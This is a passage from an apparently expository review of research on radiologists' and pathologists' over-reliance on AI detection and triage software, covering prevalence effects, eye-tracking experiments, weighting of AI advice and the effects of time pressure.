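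*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined prevalence and AI together. The study used 758 old screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, who did not know the proportion of cancers, read the set without AI, then again six weeks later with an AI score for each examination and prompts on the image. Both times, two of the three read each mammogram and discussed any that either found suspicious.

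| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women cleared (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) |
| Study, half cancers, no AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
| Study, half cancers, with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) |

The study radiologists found many more cancers than the original readers and raised many more false alarms, as one would expect if they had noticed that cancer was common. The AI's threshold had been set for ordinary screening, and the radiologists moved partway towards it when they could see the AI's results. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 others, but they also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They most often dropped a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle. Their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

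The original readers were different radiologists, who also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference between the first two rows. The reading with AI always came second, so familiarity with the task may have contributed to the later changes. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists reading a low-risk list to shift in the opposite direction, finding fewer cancers and raising fewer false alarms, but they didn't test such a list.

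Putting unflagged scans in their own list may also affect how thoroughly readers search them. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) had 15 people search simulated baggage X-rays for weapons. In one set, a symbol before each bag reliably indicated whether the chance of a weapon was 50% or 6%, with the two kinds of bag mixed together. People learned roughly what the symbols meant and gave up sooner on empty bags after the 6% symbol, but they didn't miss reliably more weapons. The researchers concluded that people mainly build up their expectations over several dozen images. If so, a missing flag in a mixed queue would have a modest effect, and a long run of unflagged scans would have a larger one. But other experiments with such cues have found more misses, and Patterson and Kunar also mixed their announced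 and unannounced images, so the matter isn't settled.

### From 10% to 1.2%

In the thousand-scan example, 10% of all scans showed the targeted disease. Without a flag, the probability is

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) / [prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × specificity]

= 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) = 10/820, or about 1.2%.

When a scan is unflagged, the odds of disease fall from 1:9 to 1:81. The radiologist therefore needs evidence from the image nine times as strong to be as suspicious of it as of a scan from an unsorted queue. A faint smudge that would justify reporting a possible bleed in the unsorted queue may not justify it in an unflagged scan.

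A thorough search gains less among unflagged scans because fewer of them show disease. Suppose a quick search finds 80% of the diseased scans, and a thorough one that takes two minutes longer per scan finds 95%. In the unsorted queue, the thorough search finds 15 more diseased scans per 1,000, or one for every 2.2 hours of extra reading. Among the 820 unflagged scans, it finds 1.5 more, or one for every 18 hours. Among the flagged scans, it finds one more for every 27 minutes. A radiologist with limited time who cared only about this disease would find more of it by moving time from unflagged scans to flagged ones.

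But patients may have other urgent conditions that the software doesn't check for. Suppose that 2% of scans show such a condition, and that these conditions are unrelated to the software's flags. About 16 of the 820 unflagged scans will then show one, compared with 10 that show the targeted disease. A missing flag is no reason to search less carefully for these other conditions, but a radiologist who goes through the images faster will probably search less carefully for everything. Any one of these conditions may also be very rare, which makes it easier to miss. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most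 Likely to Be Missed*.

The calculation also assumes that the software processed every scan. If processing fails on a random 50 of the 1,000, each of those still has a 10% chance of showing disease, so about five will. The overall chance of disease on an unflagged scan rises only to about 1.7%, but roughly a third of the unflagged patients with the disease are among those 50. A radiologist who can't tell which scans failed will treat those 50 as having a 1% risk instead of 10%.

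Even for the targeted disease on processed scans, the ten cases that the software missed may be unusually small or faint, and so hard for a person to find too. Suppose a thorough search finds 70% of such cases and a quick one only 30%. The thorough search then finds four more of the ten instead of 1.5 more, and the extra reading time per additional case found falls from 18 hours to about 7. Kocak and Cuocolo expect only a partial overlap between human and AI errors, because people's errors often come from fatigue or distraction, while AI's often come from unfamiliar kinds of case or missing context. When a case is hard for both, searching more thoroughly may not always help. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets more or less at random, but tend to miss the same hard-to-see ones repeatedly.

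### Justified trust or bias?

Researchers disagree about whether a reasonable decision to search less counts as bias when it leads to a missed finding. Under the formal definition of automation bias that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, a radiologist who shortens the search because there is no flag, and then misses a bleed, has made an omission error even if a bleed was unlikely. The definition of complacency in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* requires that a person check less often than some normative rate, so a radiologist who checks as much as the odds warrant and still misses a bleed was unlucky, not complacent. Applying this definition requires someone to decide what the normative rate should be.

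One argument for relying on AI is that it may benefit patients overall. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects of reliance. The reader's threshold can shift towards the AI's, which trades one kind of error for another, or the reader can trust wrong suggestions and make more errors of any kind. They think screening programmes might deliberately use the threshold shift to find more cancers in high-risk groups and avoid false alarms in low-risk ones. Evans and colleagues accept that being slow to report rare things is usually wise, but doubt that this caution serves patients in screening, where a miss is generally worse than a false alarm.

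People's trust also doesn't seem to follow the odds very closely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of an aid's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked by hand. Radiologists may not know how accurate a product is on their own hospital's patients, and the FDA cleared these products expecting radiologists to read unflagged scans as usual. The odds can justify less suspicion of the targeted disease, but not a shorter search of the whole scan.

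To separate harmless trust from harmful reliance, researchers need to compare how well radiologists read the AI's false negatives with how well they read the same scans unaided. If radiologists find as much disease with the AI as without it, any reduction in effort did not harm those patients. If they find less, researchers can weigh that loss against the time saved and the extra disease found on flagged scans. False alarms on unflagged scans can help explain why radiologists missed more. Radiologists who have raised their threshold for reporting a finding should raise fewer false alarms, whereas those who are paying less attention should miss more disease without a drop in false alarms. The test set should also include diseases that the software doesn't cover and scans that it failed to process.

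Such a comparison is hard to run at a realistic prevalence. If one in every 82 unflagged scans is a false negative, a set with 50 false negatives needs 4,100 unflagged scans, and each radiologist would have to read them all twice. Researchers can use a smaller set with more disease, but the radiologists may then notice that disease is common, or that the AI is often wrong, and search more carefully than they would at work.

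## What do experiments show when the AI is wrong?

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared how well people find cancers when using an AI that has missed them with how well they find the same cancers unaided. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial program that scores regions of the image for suspicion from 0 to 100. The program showed a prompt wherever the score reached 10.

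The researchers chose the mammograms so that the program would often be wrong. It marked 26 cancers correctly, missed 14, and put false prompts on 14 of the 20 healthy mammograms.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy mammograms with false prompts: median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| Cancers the AI missed: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
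| Healthy mammograms with false prompts: length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 10 unaided but only five or six with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. With ten readers, that is about the lowest value the researchers' statistical test can produce, and it requires all ten to change in the same direction, so apparently every reader did worse with the AI.

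### Did the readers overlook the cancers or dismiss them?

A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot. Taib and colleagues, whom Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes, take the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers put less effort into the search when the AI failed to highlight the right area. (AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers as well, but the researchers' own abstract links them to the false prompts.)

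These changes in gaze are very small. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no prompts, so the difference is about 11 fixations instead of 12. A difference that small hardly seems enough to explain the loss of four or five cancers in 14. Many readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, as radiologists do when they anchor on a low AI score. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers some laboratory support for this. In one experiment, people more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place, though the same laboratory has not found this in every experiment.

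The readers handled false prompts better than one might expect from automation bias, and wrongly recalled fewer healthy women with the AI than without it. On one healthy mammogram with three prompts, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read unaided, but only two did with the AI. The study counts these prompts as false positives, but their low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 may well have reassured the readers.

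The AI may also have made readers less willing to recall anyone. They would then miss more cancers and correctly clear more healthy women, much as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' radiologists did. False alarms on healthy mammograms without prompts could help check this, but the study had only six of those.

Readers always did the reading with AI second. Practice and memory would normally improve a second reading, so the order doesn't easily explain why readers found fewer cancers with AI. It could explain some of the improvement on healthy mammograms. According to Hall, the researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one company's software and that the readers had little experience using AI.

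The AI's high error rate is a more serious limitation. Of the 20 mammograms that the researchers classed as AI-negative, 14 showed cancer, compared with 10 of the 820 unflagged scans in the thousand-scan example. The readers could not have known this, so a reader who assumed that the software was about as accurate as usual could have placed reasonable trust in it and still done badly on this test.

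### Less looking, better results

Radiologists can look at less of an image without missing more. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 breast-screening radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, both unaided and with an AI that scored suspicious regions. With the AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the region of the cancer instead of 4.4. Their total reading time barely changed.

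The readers' accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although either change could be due to chance.

The AI was seldom wrong on these mammograms, so radiologists who focused on its marks were usually looking in the right place. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who ran the experiments on rare targets. Wolfe pointed out that the AI did better alone than the radiologists did using it, and that at one setting it could have flagged every cancer while clearing half the healthy mammograms. He concluded that the radiologists could have trusted it more.

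In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study may have responded the same way when the reassurance was wrong. The two sets of results are compatible because an average over 75 cancers gives little information about the few that an accurate program misses.

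AI doesn't always narrow a radiologist's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists who saw boxes around suspected lesions found the lesions sooner, but spent longer on the whole image and looked at more of the lungs.

### Wrong answers and false marks

Some experiments give radiologists a complete answer instead of a prompt. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale that guides the next step in a patient's care. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes the design. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Sánchez (2026),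 in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists categorised correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with unaided reading. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so their accuracy without suggestions would have been somewhere between the two columns. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time unaided, a wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and a right one raised it by 20. A wrong category is also often less serious than a missed cancer. And since the AI was simulated, its wrong suggestions may not occur in the kinds of case where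 a real program fails.

A similar experiment by Pesapane and colleagues did include an unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's BI-RADS advice on 200 mammograms by one category. When six breast radiologists saw the advice first, they followed the altered version in 36% of cases. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 34%. With the advice first, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered version in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%, but each group had only two people.

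People may follow wrong advice even when they don't believe it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Experience seems to help more when the AI marks something that isn't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false mark. The radiologists read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart, and each session included both kinds of reading. This design is better than Taib and colleagues' because practice would affect both kinds of reading about equally.

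Without AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm in the falsely marked places. With AI, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. An expert who inspects a false mark can often recognise a harmless loop in an artery, but a missing mark gives them nothing to inspect. This might explain why long experience protected Taib and colleagues' readers so little.

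In Kim and colleagues' study, overall sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% with AI, and average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. But the researchers had chosen scans for the software's true and false marks rather than for aneurysms it had missed, so the study couldn't show how faster reading affects accuracy when the AI misses something. Many readers assumed that the maker had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss. Some also said that having the AI's results available encouraged complacency.

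### Lesions without marks in other experiments

Older detection software marked so many healthy mammograms that a mark was weak evidence of cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old screening mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per examination and marked 82% of the healthy ones. It marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cases.

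The radiologists recognised cancer in 42% of their readings of those cases with the software, up from 32% without it, and recalled healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%. All 19 radiologists recalled more healthy women, so they probably found some of the additional cancers because they were more willing to recall anyone. The results also combine cancers the software marked with those it didn't, so the radiologists could have missed more of the unmarked cancers and still found more in total.

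The supplement to *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, a chest X-ray experiment, describes a physician who correctly identified a lung cancer and then withdrew the finding because the software had not marked it. This example shows that a missing mark can change a reader's mind even after they have found the cancer, but not how often this happens.

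In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, the software failed to mark 13 of 65 lesions, and at least one human reader found 12 of those 13. People can often see what software misses, so it matters if they stop looking carefully. The readers also sometimes trusted the software too little. They rejected a third of its correct marks on lesions they had missed themselves (45% for faint lesions and 26% for more distinct ones).

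### When radiologists trust the AI too little

The largest of these experiments found that radiologists gave AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When participants saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% of the way toward them, but on average they became no more accurate.

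To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing it)

The odds are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the disease. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output would be on a diseased scan than on a healthy one. If the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own are independent, a perfect reasoner sets both weights, b and d, to 1. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88.

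With such weights, a missing flag in the thousand-scan example would lower the radiologist's estimate of the chance of disease from 10% to about 7.6%, instead of to about 1.2%. This is only an illustration, because the participants saw probabilities and not triage flags.

The radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own impression, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a rib partly hides a tumour. The radiologist sees very little, and the AI gives a low probability of disease for the same reason. If the radiologist treats this as independent confirmation, they count the same weak evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI reduced accuracy when its estimates were uncertain, and when radiologists had been confident, before seeing its estimate, that there was no disease. It improved accuracy when it gave a very low probability of disease, but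 that improvement is an average over many healthy patients and a few whose disease the AI had missed.

### Why the results differ

Agarwal and colleagues' main result averages over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, whereas Taib and colleagues report separately on the AI's errors. Radiologists can give the AI too little weight overall and still miss more of the disease it fails to flag than they would without it. In the illustration above, the radiologist's estimate fell from 10% to 7.6%. If that radiologist follows up any patient with at least an 8% chance of disease, the missing flag prevents the follow-up. On other patients, the same radiologist would have benefited from trusting the AI more.

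The form of the advice may matter too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, treats probabilities separately from other advice and notes that it is harder to tell when such precise advice contradicts a person's opinion. For example, a radiologist who thinks an abnormality is 20% likely can move a little towards an AI estimate of 35%. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw a single category, which they could accept or reject. A missing prompt is even easier to accept, because the reader only has to move on.

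The tasks also differed. Agarwal and colleagues' participants used a slider to enter a probability for each abnormality on a list, which would have forced them to think about each one. Taib and colleagues' readers had to search the image for places worth reporting. Having to rate a particular abnormality probably makes it harder to overlook, though none of these studies compared the two tasks directly.

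In the experiments, incentives explain less than one might expect. Agarwal and colleagues offered some participants a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. They set no time limit, and participants took almost three minutes per patient. But participants in an experiment don't face lawsuits. Two of Kim and colleagues' readers said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up an aneurysm the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was real. That pressure would encourage people to accept false marks, and it wouldn't protect a patient whose scan had no mark.

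Individual radiologists also differ widely from the average. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, only 48% of radiologists did better with AI. Some of the disagreement between these experiments could therefore come from differences in who the readers were, especially in experiments with only six or ten readers.

### More cancers found, and different ones missed

In this hypothetical example, an AI finds 90% of cancers, and readers detect 95% of those with its prompts and 85% without them. For the 10% the AI misses, the example uses Taib and colleagues' detection rates of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The last column shows what would happen if readers used the prompts but stayed as vigilant about the cancers the AI missed as they are without AI.

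| Out of 1,000 cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI | Found with AI if vigilance held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 that the AI finds | 765 | 855 | 855 |
| 100 that the AI misses | 71 | 39 | 71 |
| Total | 836 | 894 | 926 |
| Overall sensitivity | 83.6% | 89.4% | 92.6% |

The AI helps overall, because readers find 90 more of the cancers it marks and 32 fewer of those it misses. But those 32 patients are worse off than they would have been without it. A hospital that looked only at overall sensitivity would see an improvement of almost six percentage points and have no reason to suspect that it could have been nine without the 32 additional misses.

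The result depends heavily on how many cancers the AI finds. With the other figures unchanged, readers do better with the AI only if it finds more than about 76% of cancers. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI found 26 of 40 cancers, or 65%. At that rate, the AI in the example would reduce overall sensitivity from 80.1% to 75.4%. With a nearly perfect AI, like the one in Gommers and colleagues' study, the same readers would gain about ten percentage points.

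Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts Taib and colleagues' results with a study from the following week, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane attributes the difference to the human reader. The reader may be part of the reason, but the example shows that readers with the same habits can do better with AI on one set of mammograms and worse on another.

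The calculation is less favourable to triage software, because a triage flag gives no location and so may not help the radiologist find disease once the scan is open. If readers still detect 85% of the flagged cases but only 39% of those the software missed, overall sensitivity falls from 83.6% to 80.4%. Flagged patients would still have their scans read sooner, which in a stroke can matter more than a few points of sensitivity, but radiologists would miss more diagnoses overall.

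### From mammograms to triage flags

These experiments give good reason to think that readers can miss visible disease because an AI did not point it out. But they don't reliably show how often this would happen with triage software, so a missing flag might not cut detection from 71% to 39%.

A missing flag would stand out less in the thousand-scan example than in Taib and colleagues' experiment. At least 40 of their 60 mammograms carried a prompt, so an image without one was fairly unusual and might have seemed especially reassuring. In the thousand-scan example, 82% of scans have no flag, so a radiologist may barely notice when one is missing. If so, its absence would have less effect on any single reading, though the prevalence effect could still build up over a long run of such scans. Patterson and Kunar's experiments with text messages suggest that the problem isn't limited to marks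 on an image, although their participants weren't radiologists.

Test sets with unusually high rates of disease and AI error could also bias the results in either direction. If readers notice the high rates and search more carefully than they would at work, the experiment will underestimate over-reliance. If they don't notice, they may seem reckless for trusting the software, even though it would deserve much more trust in an ordinary clinic.

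These studies also include few cases that the AI missed. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with simulated AI results. This design allows a direct comparison, but only four of the 90 results were false negatives. With so few, one unusually easy or difficult image can change the result a lot. Adding more readers doesn't solve this, because they all see the same four images.

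A mammogram reader is also looking for one disease, the same one as the AI, and the experiments above measured performance only on abnormalities that the AI was supposed to find. They can't show whether a missing flag on a head CT would make a radiologist less suspicious of bleeding alone or less careful with the whole scan. If it made the radiologist less careful with the whole scan, the software would harm patients with other diseases without helping them.

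## Does time pressure increase reliance on the AI?

Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit in their experiment, and participants spent almost three minutes per chest X-ray, which a radiologist with a long queue could rarely do. The common assumption that over-reliance gets worse when radiologists hurry combines three claims. Hurried radiologists may make more mistakes, with or without AI. They may follow wrong advice more often. Or they may follow it no more often but shift their judgement further towards it, which makes each error larger.

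Suppose radiologists with plenty of time find 70% of the bleeds the software has missed when they work unaided, and 50% when they can see that there is no flag. Under time pressure, they find 55% unaided. If they find 35% with the software, time pressure has caused more misses, but the software still lowers detection by 20 percentage points. If they find only 20%, the software lowers detection by 35 points, and time pressure has increased their reliance on it. A count of errors on busy shifts can't distinguish these two cases.

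### Errors on busy shifts

Radiologists who read more scans in a shift do seem to make more errors per scan. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, studied seven years of CT and MRI scans at an American academic hospital. They collected errors from corrected reports and from a routine check in which radiologists reviewed three randomly chosen scans per shift. On shifts of 19 scans or fewer, there were 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans, and on shifts of 67 to 90 there were 3.03. (The paper gives this as 226% higher, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher.)

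Ivanovic and colleagues didn't adjust for how difficult the scans were. They think busy shifts may include more simple scans, in which case the true effect of workload would be larger. But they also chose the cutoffs between light and heavy shifts that gave the most statistically significant split, which tends to exaggerate differences.

*Effect of Shift Schedule and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* covers a much larger data set, but is less informative than its size suggests. It includes 2.9 million examinations from a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read scans remotely. Reviewers identified 4,294 major errors. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

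But a radiologist who reads 120 scans has twice as many chances to make an error as one who reads 60. If every scan were equally likely to be misread, the average size of the shift in which an error occurred would be

mean + variance/mean = 67.6 + 60.2²/67.6 ≈ 121 examinations

where 60.2 is the standard deviation of the number of examinations per shift. That is almost exactly what the researchers observed, so this comparison gives no reason to think that busy radiologists make more errors per scan. A Dutch study by Kasalak and colleagues may have the same problem. According to Radiology Business, its radiologists worked 21% harder on days when they made an error in reading a CT scan.

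Tiredness is also hard to separate from haste. Errors in the teleradiology practice peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift, but AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports that Kasalak and colleagues found no significant rise towards the end of the day. Trainees may be more vulnerable to a heavy workload. In another Radiology Business report, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found that trainees had nearly three times the odds of a miss on high-volume shifts.

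Patient Safety Solutions describes an analysis of brain and spine scans that linked errors to longer reading times as well as busier shifts. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT scans with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes to report and comparison scans took 25.0, though there were only 27 CT scans. These records don't show that misread scans were the ones read fastest, but difficult scans take longer and are easier to misread, which could hide the harm from rushing.

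An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the pace. When five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at twice their normal speed, they made 16 major misses in 60 scans, compared with 6 in 60 at their normal speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed. The experiment was very small, but it is better evidence that haste itself causes misses than the teleradiology records, which cover millions of examinations.

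### Phone calls in the reading room

Interruptions take time and may make a radiologist lose their place in a scan. In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (2018), Drew, Williams and colleagues gave 18 radiologists 45 minutes to read 11 cases. During two of four difficult CT scans, a phone rang about three minutes into the reading, and a recorded voice asked for a quick opinion on another patient.

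After the first call, the radiologists spent over two minutes longer on the interrupted scan than on a comparable one, not counting time spent on the other patient's scan. When they returned, they looked more at the dictation screen and less at the images. Their accuracy didn't fall. But each difficult scan contained only one or two abnormalities, and Drew and colleagues point out that a single call was unlikely to come at just the moment that would make someone overlook one.

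Other experiments did find a loss of accuracy. When 23 radiologists looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, 30-second interruptions made them less accurate on subtle cases and more accurate on normal ones, so they had become more likely to call an X-ray normal. That shift would be dangerous on a scan the AI hadn't flagged. Health Imaging's *Interruptions during mammogram reading increase inaccuracies, radiologist burnout* reports the opposite effect in nine breast radiologists, who recalled more women when interrupted and were less accurate overall.

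*Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy?* (Balint, Steenburg and Lin, 2014) examined real phone calls. Each additional call above the average in the hour before a trainee's preliminary report was associated with 12% higher odds of a major error, according to Health Imaging's *Bad call*. The calls may not have caused all of that increase, because a busy hospital produces more scans and more phone calls at the same time.

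### Pathologists with ten seconds

None of this work on speed and interruptions involved AI. The best evidence on whether haste makes experts rely on AI more comes from pathology, in which doctors examine tissue samples. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds, though the experts could still answer late.

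*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller analysis of the same experiment. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) uses the same participants to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The three papers therefore do not independently confirm one another.

To measure how much weight an expert gave the AI, the researchers used

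weight = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

where "first" is the expert's unaided estimate and "final" is the one made with the AI. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and answered 30% gave it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the expert kept the first estimate, and 1 means that they copied the AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which a weight of about 0.5 was reasonable for good independent advice, while people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.3.

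The researchers also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. Because one kind of genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. The table gives errors in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
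| Average weight given to the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned estimates | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average weight in the overturned estimates | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but it led experts to change 38 correct answers to wrong ones and only 29 wrong answers to correct ones. The 38 errors are about 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI. The rate must be higher among estimates where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, because this error was possible only in those cases.

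Time pressure didn't change the number of overturned answers, meaning answers that went from right to wrong. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the counts are so small that the true rate under pressure could still be about four percentage points higher or lower. People could also give the AI more weight under time pressure without overturning more answers. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI wrongly gives 60%. Giving the AI a weight of 0.48 moves the expert's estimate to about 39%, and a weight of 0.54 under time pressure moves it to about 42%. Both estimates are on the wrong side of 25%, so each counts as one overturned answer, but the error is larger under time pressure.

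Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, which seems too strong. The average error in the overturned estimates was 8 points larger with the countdown, but with 19 estimates in each group and wide variation between them, this could easily be chance. The additional weight of 0.07 adds only about 4 points when the AI and the expert are 60 points apart, so some of the difference probably comes from which images and experts happened to be involved.

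The increase in average weight across all advice, from 0.48 to 0.54, is better supported (p = 0.017), but greater trust in the AI may not fully explain it. The formula ignores direction, so if the expert who started at 20% had dropped to 10% after seeing the AI's 40%, the weight would still be 0.25. Hurried people may give less consistent answers from one round to the next, which would raise the measured weight even if they ignored the AI.

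The researchers also ran a regression that takes direction into account. With the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Noisier first estimates could produce the same pattern, since they would predict the final answer less well. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so it's unknown how much their answers would have changed anyway, and some of the 38 overturned answers may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

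The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate (coefficient 0.74) than when it was further away (0.30). In the analysis of confirmation bias, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave wrong advice more weight when it resembled their own mistake, but that this tendency was weaker under time pressure. Hurried experts apparently relied on the AI more but cared less whether it agreed with them. Results from outside medicine are mixed, and some studies found that people relied on automation less when time was short.

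### From tissue samples to scans

No published radiology experiment appears to have varied both time limits and AI errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane and colleagues planted errors in an AI's advice on mammograms, but varied only whether radiologists saw the advice and a heat map explaining it. Becker's Hospital Review's *A pitfall to AI in radiology diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with right or wrong AI advice. The physicians tended to align with the advice and to decide faster, but the researchers measured their time instead of limiting it. Accepting advice may save time, so the faster decisions don't show that time pressure made physicians accept it.

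The pathology experiment is relevant because it tested trained experts on a routine visual task with an AI that made realistic mistakes. But that AI always gave a number that a hurried expert could move towards, and an unflagged scan gives none. Estimating the share of tumour cells in a small image also takes much less searching than reading a CT scan made up of hundreds of images. Radiologists usually miss a bleed because they don't look at it for long enough or because they dismiss it. Time pressure could therefore do more harm on unflagged scans than it did in pathology, though it could do less if busy radiologists barely notice that a flag is missing.

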